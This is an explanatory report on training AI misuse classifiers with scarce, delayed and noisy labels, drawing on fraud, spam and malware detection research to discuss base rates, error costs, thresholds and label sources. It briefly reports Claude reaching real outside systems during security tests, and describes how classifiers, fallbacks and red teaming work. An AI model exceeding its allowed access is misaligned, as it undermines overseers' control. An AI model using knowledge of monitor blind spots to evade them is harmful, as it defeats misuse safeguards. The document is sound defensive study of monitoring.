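# Training AI misuse classifiers on scarce labels: lessons from fraud, spam and malware detection

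## What fraud, spam and malware filters share with AI misuse classifiers

A misuse classifier is a model that scores exchanges between a user and an AI system for signs of seriously harmful use, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. AI companies run these classifiers alongside the main model, which is itself trained to refuse harmful requests. As in ordinary machine learning, a team gathers examples of harmful and harmless use and trains a model to tell them apart. But confirmed cases of serious misuse are few, and the team may learn late or never whether a suspicious conversation was really misuse. People who are blocked also tend to change how they ask. Banks, mail providers and antivirus companies have faced versions of these problems for decades, and researchers in those fields have published much about what went wrong.

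### Three older filters

A card-fraud system decides whether a card's rightful holder made a given payment. Lucas and Jurgovsky (2020), in *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning*, divide the evidence into details of the payment (its time and amount, whether the customer tapped the card or typed in the number, how the customer proved their identity), of the cardholder and card, and of the merchant (chiefly its trade and country). One payment provides little information, so systems also compare it with earlier payments on the same card. Alerts go to investigators, who consult the cardholder and record the payment as genuine or fraudulent. Because investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, Lucas and Jurgovsky discuss grading a system only on the first fifth of the fraud it finds, starting from the top of its ranked list.

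A spam filter uses an email's sender, subject line, text and formatting code to decide whether the email is unsolicited advertising from a stranger. Fawcett points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2003) that the harm from a mistake depends heavily on what happens to flagged messages. If the server deletes them, it may destroy important mail without anyone knowing. If the filter moves them to a low-priority folder, the owner can still find them. The owner can also check the filter's decisions without being paid, since anyone can recognise spam in their own inbox.

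A malware detector decides whether a program is malicious. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2024) describes detectors that work from the program file itself, from data in the file's header, or from logs of what the program did when it ran. Antivirus products also assign malicious programs to families, such as ransomware or malware aimed at bank accounts, because the people who deal with an infection usually need to know more than that a program is malicious. Labelling takes expertise because an analyst may have to take a program apart to find out what it does, and Ceschin and colleagues call the analyst a bottleneck in the learning process.

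### Where a misuse classifier sits in an AI service

The input to an AI misuse classifier is mostly text, and it often includes text the user didn't type. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that its classifiers run on every request and review everything the model reads, including stored memory, web search results and files. A classifier can therefore block a user's request because of a document someone else wrote.

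Companies can check for misuse before, during or after the model's reply. In OpenAI's developer guide *Safety checks*, the answer does not start streaming until the request has passed the check. A check can also run while the model is writing and cut the answer off partway. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that scans messages in all conversations. A fast classifier picks out those that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model judges them and blocks high-risk replies. Other checks run after the reply is complete. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess the conversation after each of its responses and give it a priority score for human review.

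The response to a flag varies more in AI misuse detection than in fraud, spam or malware detection. The mildest response is a switch to a weaker model. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system usually sends the request to a less capable Claude model and notifies the user. The response also depends on the kind of misuse suspected. On Opus 5, a sister model, a request for help with offensive hacking may fall back to an older model, while the system blocks an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

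Other flags go to human reviewers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for suspected violence. Trained reviewers read the flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour, then dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the account. Users can appeal. If the reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. For biological and cyber risks, OpenAI can also take steps short of a ban, such as adding monitoring or removing certain capabilities, and a business whose users repeatedly break the rules can lose all access.

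One score may feed several decisions, and a mistake in some does far more harm than in others. A student whose question about viruses goes to a weaker model gets a slightly worse answer, while a researcher whose account is wrongly banned may lose months of work.

### Counting the errors

Mistakes are counted the same way for all four kinds of filter. A *positive* is a harmful case (a fraud, spam message, malicious program or misuse attempt), and a *negative* is a harmless one. In an invented example, a classifier scores 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

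| | Harmful (100) | Harmless (99,900) |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 true positives | 999 false positives |
| **Not flagged** | 20 false negatives | 98,901 true negatives |

The *base rate* is the share of all traffic that is harmful, here 0.1%. *Recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags (80 of 100, or 80%). The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags (999 of 99,900, or 1%). *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (80 of 1,079, or only 7.4%). The *flag rate* is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly (1,079 of 100,000, or just under 1.1%).

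Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a *threshold*, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also bothers more innocent people. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide for choosing a threshold. The classifier in the table is right 98.98% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Fawcett called accuracy misleading for spam, where one kind of error does much more harm than the other. Accuracy is far more misleading when harm is rare.

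These definitions matter when reading published figures for misuse classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic. This flag rate puts an upper limit on how many harmless requests the system blocked, but it doesn't measure how much misuse got through. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% measures agreement with the stronger classifier rather than recall of all misuse, because it excludes any misuse that both miss.

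The meaning of "positive" can also vary. In Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a false positive is a flag on content outside the area that the company has chosen to restrict. That area includes much professional virology and toxicology, because the same knowledge could serve a weapons programme. Blocking a vaccine researcher whose work falls in that area therefore counts as a correct detection, though it would be a false positive if "positive" meant a harmful case.

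### Fawcett's list

In 2003 Fawcett described the problem of filtering spam "in vivo", meaning on a live account where mail arrives over months and a person depends on the result. He thought most researchers missed most of this problem because they treated filtering as sorting a fixed set of texts. He listed several difficulties: the two classes are unequal in size and their shares keep shifting, errors do unequal and uncertain amounts of harm, what the filter must detect changes, and intelligent adversaries work against it. He also included the complicated text processing that spam requires, which matters less here. The list applies to card fraud and malware with little change, and it is convenient for comparing them with AI misuse.

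Fawcett had limited data on how the share of spam in email shifts. It ranged from 16.6% to 88.2% across research collections, but this may only reflect differences between people. To measure change over time, he combined another man's archive of spam from 2002, about 146 messages a week, with his own saved legitimate mail, about 12 a week. Spam made up between 67% and 99% of this composite mailbox each week. Combining two people's mail gives weak evidence, and Fawcett warned that such archives probably hold more spam than an average user gets. His better example came from Kristian Eide, who counted the spam and legitimate mail he received over one month while comparing spam filters. The daily share of spam in Eide's mailbox ranged from 32% to 90%.

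A swing of that size can change which filter is the better one. Fawcett showed this with a quantity from earlier work on classifier costs, which gives the weight that missed spam should carry in a comparison of two filters. If *p* is the share of spam,

weight = (*p* × cost of a miss) / (*p* × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × cost of a false positive)

Suppose that losing a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through. On the day when 32% of Eide's mail was spam, catching spam gets a weight of 0.04, so a filter's score depends almost entirely on sparing legitimate mail. On the day when 90% was spam, the weight is 0.47, and catching spam matters nearly as much as sparing legitimate mail. A cautious filter could therefore score better on the first day and an aggressive one on the second, even if neither filter changed.

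The factor of ten was an assumption, since it is uncertain how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Fawcett found that researchers set such numbers more or less by hand. One counted a false positive as twice as bad as a miss. Another group tried ratios of 1, 10 and 100, and a data-mining contest capped the false positive rate at 1% without giving a reason. He thought that only the owner of the mailbox knows how much a lost message matters, so the owner should be able to set the balance between the two errors.

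With AI misuse, a miss can be worse than a false positive. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it reasoned that misuse could be catastrophic, whereas a false positive meant an answer from a weaker model. Its classifier also blocked requests that were very likely harmless, which the company calls a safety margin. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier on more carefully drawn rules, and in its own tests the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Like a spam folder, the fallback model makes false positives harmless enough that the operator can tolerate many of them. The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate than it was for Fawcett's mailbox owner. It would fall on strangers, and Anthropic bases its estimate on tests of what the model could help someone do.

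Later researchers call this changing target *concept drift*, a change over time in what harmful or harmless traffic looks like that makes a trained classifier perform worse. Fawcett searched the 2002 archive week by week for words that suddenly became more common than chance would explain. Some, like "free" and "click", came back all year. "Nigeria", "lagos" and "beneficiary" surged together in week 18, when a wave of letters offered a share of a secret bank account. "Christmas" rose late in the year, as it presumably does every year. In April 2003 sellers flooded inboxes with offers of playing cards showing Iraq's most wanted men, and soon afterwards few of the words peculiar to that campaign helped predict spam. He concluded that spam has overlapping constant, seasonal and sudden patterns rather than drifting steadily from one form to the next. A filter that discards old spam examples too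 quickly will therefore receive similar spam again.

Harmless traffic also drifts. Lucas and Jurgovsky note that cardholders' buying habits change with the seasons. AI misuse has a further source of change, because the company itself keeps changing which requests its models may answer. Opus 5 answers biology questions that its successor, Opus 5.5, passes to a weaker model, since Anthropic judged the newer model more capable in biology. The same message can therefore need the opposite label after a new release.

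These problems differ from most of machine learning because they involve adversaries. Elsewhere, as Fawcett observed, nobody expects the data to react to the analysis. When he wrote, spammers were already disguising words that filters looked for, and he expected them to find a way round any new filter eventually. One remedy he suggested was for defenders to keep their methods secret. OpenAI does some of this today. Its system card is a public summary of an internal report, and the company withholds details that could help attackers. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes persistent actors who continuously test the company's safeguards. They include suspected state-sponsored groups and commercial spyware vendors, who can presumably put far more effort into a single target than a spammer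 would.

### Where the comparison strains

Two differences are not on Fawcett's list. The first is that serious AI misuse appears to be much rarer. Spam was often the majority of Eide's mailbox, and Ceschin and colleagues describe dozens of attacks among thousands of harmless samples. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later searched that traffic with one of its own models and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for biological harm, roughly nine per million chats. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from red teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat a safeguard so that its weaknesses can be fixed. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This does not give a base rate for ordinary users, because contractors are not the general public and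 the search could find only what the model recognised. But it does show that a very large body of traffic can yield no confirmed positives.

The other difference is that victims of fraud and spam see the evidence. A cardholder can spot a payment they never made, and an email user sees the spam that the filter missed. In a conversation with an AI system, the user is the only person present, and a user who got help with a weapon has good reason not to report it. Anyone harmed as a result may never learn that an AI system played a part. Anthropic's own investigators identified the cases in the company's threat report.

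Which lessons from fraud, spam and malware filtering survive, then, when harmful cases are far rarer than fraud and often nobody reports them?

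## Working out base rates, error costs and review capacity before training

Before training a classifier, a team can work out how good it must be from three numbers: the base rate, the cost of each kind of mistake, and how many flagged cases its reviewers can read in a day. This lesson from fraud, spam and malware detection applies almost unchanged to AI misuse, where it matters more because harm is rarer. A team that skips the calculation may spend months on a classifier with excellent test results and then find that almost every alert is false. Security researchers still make this mistake. In *Machine Learning in Computer Security Is Difficult to Fix*, Biggio (2024) comments on a review of ten years of papers from leading security conferences, which found that neglecting the base rate was one of the common errors. Biggio adds that when attacks are very rare, even an extremely low false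 positive rate is usually unacceptable.

### The base-rate fallacy

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) explains the base-rate fallacy with the example of a medical test. The test is right for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because among a million people the test would detect 99 of the 100 who are ill but also give a positive result to about 10,000 who are healthy. People who hear of the test's accuracy and forget how rare the disease is will guess far too high.

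The same reasoning gives the precision of any classifier. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Harmful cases that the classifier flags make up *b* × *r* of all traffic, and harmless cases that it flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*. Precision is the first quantity divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Axelsson applied this formula to software that detects network break-ins and showed that when attacks are very rare, false alarms limit the system far more than missed attacks do. He imagined a small site that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. With the same false positive rate but 70% recall, precision would fall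 only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would fall to about 2%, even with perfect recall.

Axelsson had to assume his base rate because real figures for attempted intrusions were hard to get. He also had no experimental data on how security staff cope with false alarms. Studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

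### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose an AI service handles 10 million exchanges a day, each a user's message and the model's reply, and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which is about the share of all traffic that Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ refused. Each day the classifier flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 95 / 5,095, or about 1.9%.

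Half of the flags are right when true and false flags are equal in number, which requires *f* = *b* × *r* / (1 − *b*). Here that is 0.00095%, about 1/53 of the classifier's actual rate. Better recall would hardly help, because catching all 100 harmful exchanges would only raise precision from 1.9% to 2.0%.

A false positive rate of 0.05% looks small because it is measured against an enormous amount of harmless traffic. Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) quote Axelsson's advice to compare false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect. By that measure, the service has about 50 false flags for every harmful exchange.

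Suppose the company has reviewers who can read 300 cases a day. Each day's flags would take them 17 days. If they read 300 flags at random, they would see only about six of the 95 harmful exchanges. The company could hire 17 times as many reviewers, let the system act on flags without review, or raise the threshold. Suppose a higher threshold gives a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 0.002%. The system then flags 70 harmful and 200 harmless exchanges a day, which the team can handle, and precision rises to 26%. But it misses 30 harmful exchanges a day, compared with five at the lower threshold. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how much harm each missed exchange does.

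### When to act on a suspicion

Let *F* be the cost of a false flag, *M* the cost of a miss, and *p* the probability that a particular exchange is harmful. If the system acts, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does damage only when the exchange is harmless. If it doesn't act, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false flag, the system should act on any exchange whose probability of misuse is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. That includes an exchange that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

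Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment even when it is probably genuine. In his illustration, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a genuine one. If it approves the payment, it loses the whole amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is genuine. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. Thresholds for AI misuse should also vary with the stakes, so a request for help with a pathogen needs a lower threshold than a request for a phishing email.

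Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In the cost table for a well-known set of German loan data, refusing a good customer cost 1 and refusing a bad one cost 0, even though the bank has the same money after either refusal. The 1 stood for lost profit, which belongs in the table as a gain from lending to good customers. Likewise, a company that counts a helpful answer as a gain should not also count refusing to give one as a loss.

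In the running example, if the service refuses every flagged exchange, it wrongly refuses 5,000 exchanges and prevents 95 misses. This is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about 53 false flags. A precision of 1.9% may be good enough for automatic refusals, though it would exhaust a human reviewer. Precision is an average over everything flagged, so an exchange that only just crosses the threshold is less likely to be harmful than the typical flagged one, and the cost rule has to hold for that exchange too. The rule also needs an actual probability of harm, and a classifier's raw score may not be one.

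Standard quality measures may not reflect what a classifier's errors cost. *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud with Limited and Imbalanced Data* (Showalter and Wu, 2019) compared five learning methods on 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. It assigned a cost to each kind of outcome and found that the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, did not correlate with the money saved. This result depends on the assumed costs and on two days of payments. Still, F1 ignores the costs of false alarms and missed fraud, so there is little reason to expect the classifier with the highest F1 to be the cheapest.

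For spam filters, by contrast, a false positive does more harm than a miss. Fawcett quotes the programmer Paul Graham, who considered false positives "more like bugs" and treated the share of spam caught as a matter of performance. Ken Schneider of the filtering company Brightmail argued that losing even a little legitimate mail defeats the purpose of a filter, because users then have to search the spam folder. One research group filtered a message only if the probability of spam exceeded 99.9%, compared with the 0.1% threshold above. Under the cost rule, a 99.9% threshold means that losing a legitimate message is 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through.

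For catastrophic misuse, the harm from misses may outweigh the harm from false flags, but a single missed exchange is not as bad as a catastrophe. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, relays OpenAI's finding that making a biological weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions. A company that misses one exchange will therefore usually have other chances to notice. The expected harm of a miss is the harm of a successful attack multiplied by the chance that the missed answer leads to one. If an attack were a billion times as bad as a false flag and the chance were one in a million, a miss would be as bad as 1,000 false flags. Both inputs are guesses, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

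### Choosing without knowing the costs

A team can often choose well despite such uncertainty. The cost curves of Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, show how a classifier performs at every combination of base rate and error costs. The horizontal axis, *x*, is the weight on misses that Fawcett calculated for spam, with the base rate in place of the share of spam. The vertical axis, *y*, is the expected cost, as a fraction of what a classifier that got every case wrong would cost:

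*y* = (1 − *r*) × *x* + *f* × (1 − *x*)

A classifier with a fixed threshold is then a straight line that runs from its false positive rate on the left to its miss rate on the right. Flagging nothing gives a line from 0 up to 1, and flagging everything gives a line from 1 down to 0. A classifier is worth using only where its line is below both of these. The base rate must be that of live traffic, which may differ from the rate in test data. For example, Drummond and Holte mention a research dataset of DNA sequences in which half the examples are positive, while in real DNA the ratio is nearer one to 20.

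For the service with 100 harmful exchanges a day, the lowest lines are as follows.

| Cost of a miss, in false flags | Cheapest option |
|---|---|
| Under 3 | Flag nothing |
| 3 to 192 | Strict setting (recall 70%, false positive rate 0.002%) |
| 192 to 2 million | Lenient setting (recall 95%, false positive rate 0.05%) |
| Over 2 million | Flag everything |

A team that can't say whether a miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags or 100,000 would choose the lenient setting either way. Flagging everything can make sense for one subject, though it sounds absurd for a whole service. Anthropic came close to this when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. The curves compare options but don't show the total damage, which depends on how much harm each error does.

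In a second, less encouraging paper, *Learning to Live with False Alarms*, Drummond and Holte calculated how well the best possible classifier can do when harmful and harmless cases overlap. In their most favourable example of two overlapping bell curves, the classifier removed 80% of the cost when the two kinds of error carried equal weight overall, about half at an imbalance of 10 to 1, and about a quarter at 50 to 1. They concluded that learning algorithms can do little when rare events are not very costly, and that people must put up with many false alarms when rare events are costly.

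The service has 100,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false flags, the imbalance after weighting for error costs is about 100 to 1. The lenient setting still has a total error cost 90% lower than flagging nothing, but only because the example assumes that harmful and harmless exchanges overlap far less than they did in Drummond and Holte's calculation. That assumption may be too optimistic for AI misuse, because a student and an attacker can send the same question, and a classifier that reads only the question can't tell them apart.

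### Matching the action to the threshold

The harm from a false flag depends on what the system does next, so each action needs its own threshold. *F* is the harm the action does to an innocent user, and *M* is now the harm it prevents when the user is dangerous. The values in the table are invented, and their unit is the harm of one wrongly refused request.

| Action | Cost to an innocent user | Harm averted | Act when *p* is above |
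|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from a weaker model | 0.1 | 700 | 0.014% |
| Delay for a second check | 0.2 | 900 | 0.022% |
| Refusal | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Account ban | 500 | 1,500 | 25% |

Answering with the weaker model prevents less harm than refusing, since the answer may still help a little. But it annoys users so much less that its threshold is seven times lower. Banning an account prevents more harm than refusing because it also stops later attempts, but it requires strong evidence, which few automatic flags in the running example would provide. OpenAI has people assess suspected violence before it bans an account, and their review can supply that evidence.

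The team can review only 300 cases a day, so the score of the 300th most suspicious case sets the threshold for human review, whatever the result of the cost rule. The cost rule alone would give a very low threshold, because review does little harm to an innocent user beyond some loss of privacy. Cases that score below the 300th still need some automatic response if their probability of harm justifies one.

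In network security, hackers are such a small share of users that even a good detector may flag more legitimate users than hackers, according to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*. Acting on every alert is expensive, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. An AI company could similarly delay a reply or watch an account more closely.

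### Estimating a base rate that nobody has measured

All these calculations need a base rate, but reading a random sample of traffic will not supply one. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 exchanges to have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. At 300 a day, that would take the team 1,000 days.

Estimating the base rate from the number of flags is quicker, but a small error in the assumed false positive rate can make the estimate badly wrong. The flag rate equals *b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*, so *b* = (flag rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). In the running example the flag rate is 0.05095%, and the formula correctly gives a base rate of 0.001%. If the team thinks the false positive rate is 0.049% when it is really 0.050%, its estimate of the base rate doubles. If the team thinks the false positive rate is 0.051%, the estimate falls below zero.

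Most published figures for 2025 and 2026 are counts without totals to divide them by. AI Brief's *Anthropic maps AI-enabled cyber abuse across 832 banned accounts* (2026) covers bans from March 2025 to March 2026, and 560 of those accounts had used AI to help write malware. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report about users since summer 2025. Anthropic describes the cases in its threat report as notable and novel rather than typical. Such counts include only what a company detected, and they can't be converted from people or accounts into a share of exchanges without knowing how much each person wrote.

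Anthropic searched about 133 million exchanges of contractor traffic for biological misuse. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, but did find a handful of conversations that might have had both harmful and legitimate uses. When a search of *n* independent exchanges finds nothing, the 95% upper limit on the base rate is about 3/*n*, because at that rate the chance of finding nothing is only 5%. Here the limit is one in 44 million, or about one harmful exchange every four days on a service with 10 million exchanges a day.

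This limit is much less secure than it looks. If the model that searched the transcripts detects only half of all misuse, the limit doubles. The exchanges are also not independent, because roughly 50,000 people produced them, according to The Next Web. Counting people instead gives an upper limit of one dangerous person in about 17,000. In addition, staff read only a random 30 of the 378 flagged transcripts that came from deliberate red teaming outside Anthropic's own teams. They found no misuse in those 30, but up to about a tenth of the rest could still contain it. This matters because Anthropic admits that, before April 2026, one of its vendors could probably have hired a threat actor for a red-teaming role.

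A search can also leave out relevant transcripts. Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached real outside systems during security tests, and found three incidents. Its selection method had missed some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and those contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

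The evidence is too thin to support a single figure, so the table gives a range. It varies only the amount of harm, keeping 10 million exchanges a day and the lenient setting.

| Harmful exchanges a day | Precision | False positive rate needed for 50% precision | Acting pays if the harm averted is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0000095% | 5,300 times the cost of a false flag |
| 10 | 0.19% | 0.000095% | 530 times |
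| 100 | 1.9% | 0.00095% | 53 times |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.0095% | 5 times |

Serious biological misuse may be rarer than the base rate in the first row, while help with malware is probably much more common, so a company should make a separate estimate for each kind of harm. The number of flags is between 5,000 and 6,000 a day in every row, so the company can tell before it knows the base rate that 300 reviews a day won't be enough. With the invented costs for each action, refusing all flagged exchanges is worthwhile in every row except the first, and sending them to a weaker model is worthwhile in all four.

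## Where labels come from, how late they arrive and how often they are wrong

To train or test a classifier, a team needs past cases labeled as harmful or harmless. In fraud, spam and malware detection, these labels come from people and programs that make mistakes, and many arrive weeks late.

### Cardholders, mailbox owners and antivirus engines

A bank gets its quickest labels from the investigators who follow up its alerts. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on their industrial partner's. The investigators usually check all the recent payments on a card, so one alert can also produce labels for payments that raised no alarm. Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a payment after reading their statement. The remaining payments, the vast majority, count as genuine by default once a set period, such as a month, has passed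 without a dispute. The payments labelled genuine therefore include every fraud that both the bank and the cardholder missed.

Email providers similarly assume that mail is good unless a user presses the "report spam" button. Cormack and Kołcz (2009), in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, cite studies in which people misclassified 3% to 7% of the mail they were asked to sort, while the best filters had an error rate of about 0.5%. Cormack and Kołcz also compared volunteers' labels for 80,476 messages with careful labels by specialists. The volunteers called 10.5% of the legitimate messages spam and 4.2% of the spam legitimate, and two volunteers who labelled the same message disagreed about 10% of the time. The volunteers were judging mail from the energy company Enron, which is probably harder than judging their own. One remedy, described in *Trusting Spam Reporters*,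 is to give more weight to reports from users who have been reliable before.

Filter makers also collect spam at trap addresses, which are addresses that nobody has ever used or that their owners have abandoned (DomainTools, *Security Information Exchange (SIE) Spam Email Channels*). Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to write to them, so almost everything that arrives should be spam. But Virus Bulletin's *On the relevance of spam feeds* (2010) warns that these collections can contain legitimate mail, and that a collection with too little variety lowers the detection rate of any filter that depends on it. Newsletters are a common problem, and a commentary in Virus Bulletin (2010) suggested giving them their own label, since a filter has to deal with them anyway.

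Malware researchers mostly label files by counting how many antivirus engines flag them. VirusTotal runs a file through about 70 engines and shows each verdict. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) labels a file malicious if at least five unrelated engines flag it, and benign if none does when it is scanned again at least 30 days after it first appeared. It discards the rest. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) labels an Android app malicious if at least four engines flag it and benign if none does, which leaves out about 9% of apps. Excluding the disputed files makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the test too easy, because a deployed detector must judge those files too.

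Antivirus engines often change their verdicts on whether a file is malware, which makes their votes less reliable as labels. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, had 65 engines rescan 14,423 new files every day for over a year. More than half of all verdict changes were reversed the next day. From day 50 to the end of the study, every engine kept its verdict unchanged on only 9.4% of the files. Some engines also tend to vote together, so five votes may represent fewer than five independent opinions. Requiring a minimum number of votes removes much of the instability, but of 115 research papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed, 50 accepted a single vote as proof of malware and 104 relied on a single scan.

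A file that no antivirus engine detects may still be malicious. In *MASCOT* (2025), a collection of malware source code, no engine detected 9.9% of the specimens, even though their own documentation described them as malicious. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), a collection of Mac malware, includes undetected files that researchers later linked to malicious behaviour. It therefore records how confident its compilers are that an undetected file is benign.

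### Why late labels hurt most when the target moves

The delay between an event and when its true label arrives is called *verification latency*. For malware, Ceschin and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus engines took about 19 days to detect most new threats. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that no engine had caught at first.

Label delay is a continuing problem for banks because fraud changes, and month-old labels describe last month's fraud. If a new scam lasts three weeks and the waiting period for labels is 30 days, the bank will have a complete set of labels for the scam only after it has ended.

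Training sooner creates a different error. Suppose criminals make 100 fraudulent payments today, investigators confirm ten by evening, and cardholders will dispute 80 more over the coming month. If the bank retrains tonight and labels every other payment genuine, it mislabels 90 frauds. New kinds of fraud are probably overrepresented among the 90, since the existing classifier is worst at spotting them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one classifier on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones. They complain that most research papers ignore the delay.

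Ceschin and colleagues measured the effect of late labels on a classifier for Android apps. The classifier kept learning as labels arrived, and they tested it with and without a drift detector, which discards old training data when it detects a change. The drift detector improved results considerably when labels were instant. When labels arrived a day late, the classifier with the detector lost half its precision and did worse than the one without it. They attribute this to the labels already being out of date when the detector reacts. They tested only one dataset and one kind of classifier, but antivirus companies and banks face delays much longer than a day.

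### A few wrong labels among many harmless cases

A labeller is itself a classifier, so the base-rate fallacy applies to labels too. At a base rate of 0.01%, a million exchanges include 100 harmful ones. A labeller that mistakenly marks 0.1% of the harmless exchanges as harmful produces about 1,000 false positives. Even if it also finds all 100 harmful exchanges, false positives outnumber true positives ten to one. At this base rate, people as error-prone as the spam volunteers would mark over 1,000 harmless exchanges as harmful for each harmful one they correctly labelled.

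Labelling harmful exchanges as harmless barely affects the accuracy of the "harmless" pile. If the labeller misses 20 of the 100 harmful exchanges, the pile contains 20 wrong labels in nearly a million. But the team loses a fifth of its scarce positive examples.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports a search of 1.5 million user messages for abuse directed at chatbots. When people checked the results, the word list for hateful language had a precision of 1.3%. Of all the messages that either the full set of word lists or a moderation model's harassment labels flagged, both flagged only 7%.

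Wrong labels distort test results as well as training. On the pile of 1,100 exchanges described above, a perfect classifier would flag 100 and appear to have a recall of 9%. Cormack and Kołcz calculated the effect for spam labels with a 6% error rate. A filter that is actually wrong 0.5% of the time could appear to be wrong 5.5% to 6.5% of the time, and one that is wrong 1% of the time could appear to be wrong 5% to 7% of the time, so the worse filter might look better.

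A second check helps, and it takes little work because only the exchanges labelled "harmful" need it. If a second reviewer reads those 1,100 exchanges and makes independent mistakes at the same rate, about one harmless exchange will remain among the 100 harmful ones. In practice more harmless ones will remain, because both reviewers tend to misjudge the same borderline cases.

### Labels for AI misuse

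AI companies have no equivalent of the card statement, so they must combine several sources. The delays in the table are rough estimates.

| Source | What it covers | Delay | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team records | Attacks that testers think of | None | Testers may not write like real attackers |
| Specialists applying a written policy | Cases that someone sends them | Days or weeks | They see a selected sample and differ on borderline cases |
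| Language models as labellers | Potentially all traffic | Seconds or minutes | Different models can make the same mistake |
| Appeals by banned users | Wrongful bans | Days or weeks | They reveal no missed misuse |
| Later investigations | Whole accounts and groups of accounts | Weeks or months | Most start from something already suspicious |
| Outside tips | Misuse that left visible traces | Unpredictable | They favour harms with witnesses |

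Red-team labels can be wrong even though the team knows what the tester was trying to do, because a harmful purpose does not make every message harmful. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) contains 1,164 transcripts designed to be harmful. A language model that did not see the original labels found no concretely harmful action in 105 of them, or 9%. In other transcripts, the first harmful action came several requests before the marked point. A team that labels every message in a red-team session as harmful will add many ordinary questions to a small set of positive examples.

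Specialists can judge whether an answer would help an attacker, but it takes them a long time. For *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific risks, three doctoral students in the relevant field assessed each answer independently. They used papers and patents to separate workable harmful knowledge from invented nonsense, and this fact-checking was the slowest step.

Researchers usually measure agreement between labellers with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Raw percentages can be misleading because two people who each flag 1% of conversations at random will agree on 98% of them. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model and two experts judged whether counselling replies were harmful. The model agreed with the experts on 78% to 87% of the replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

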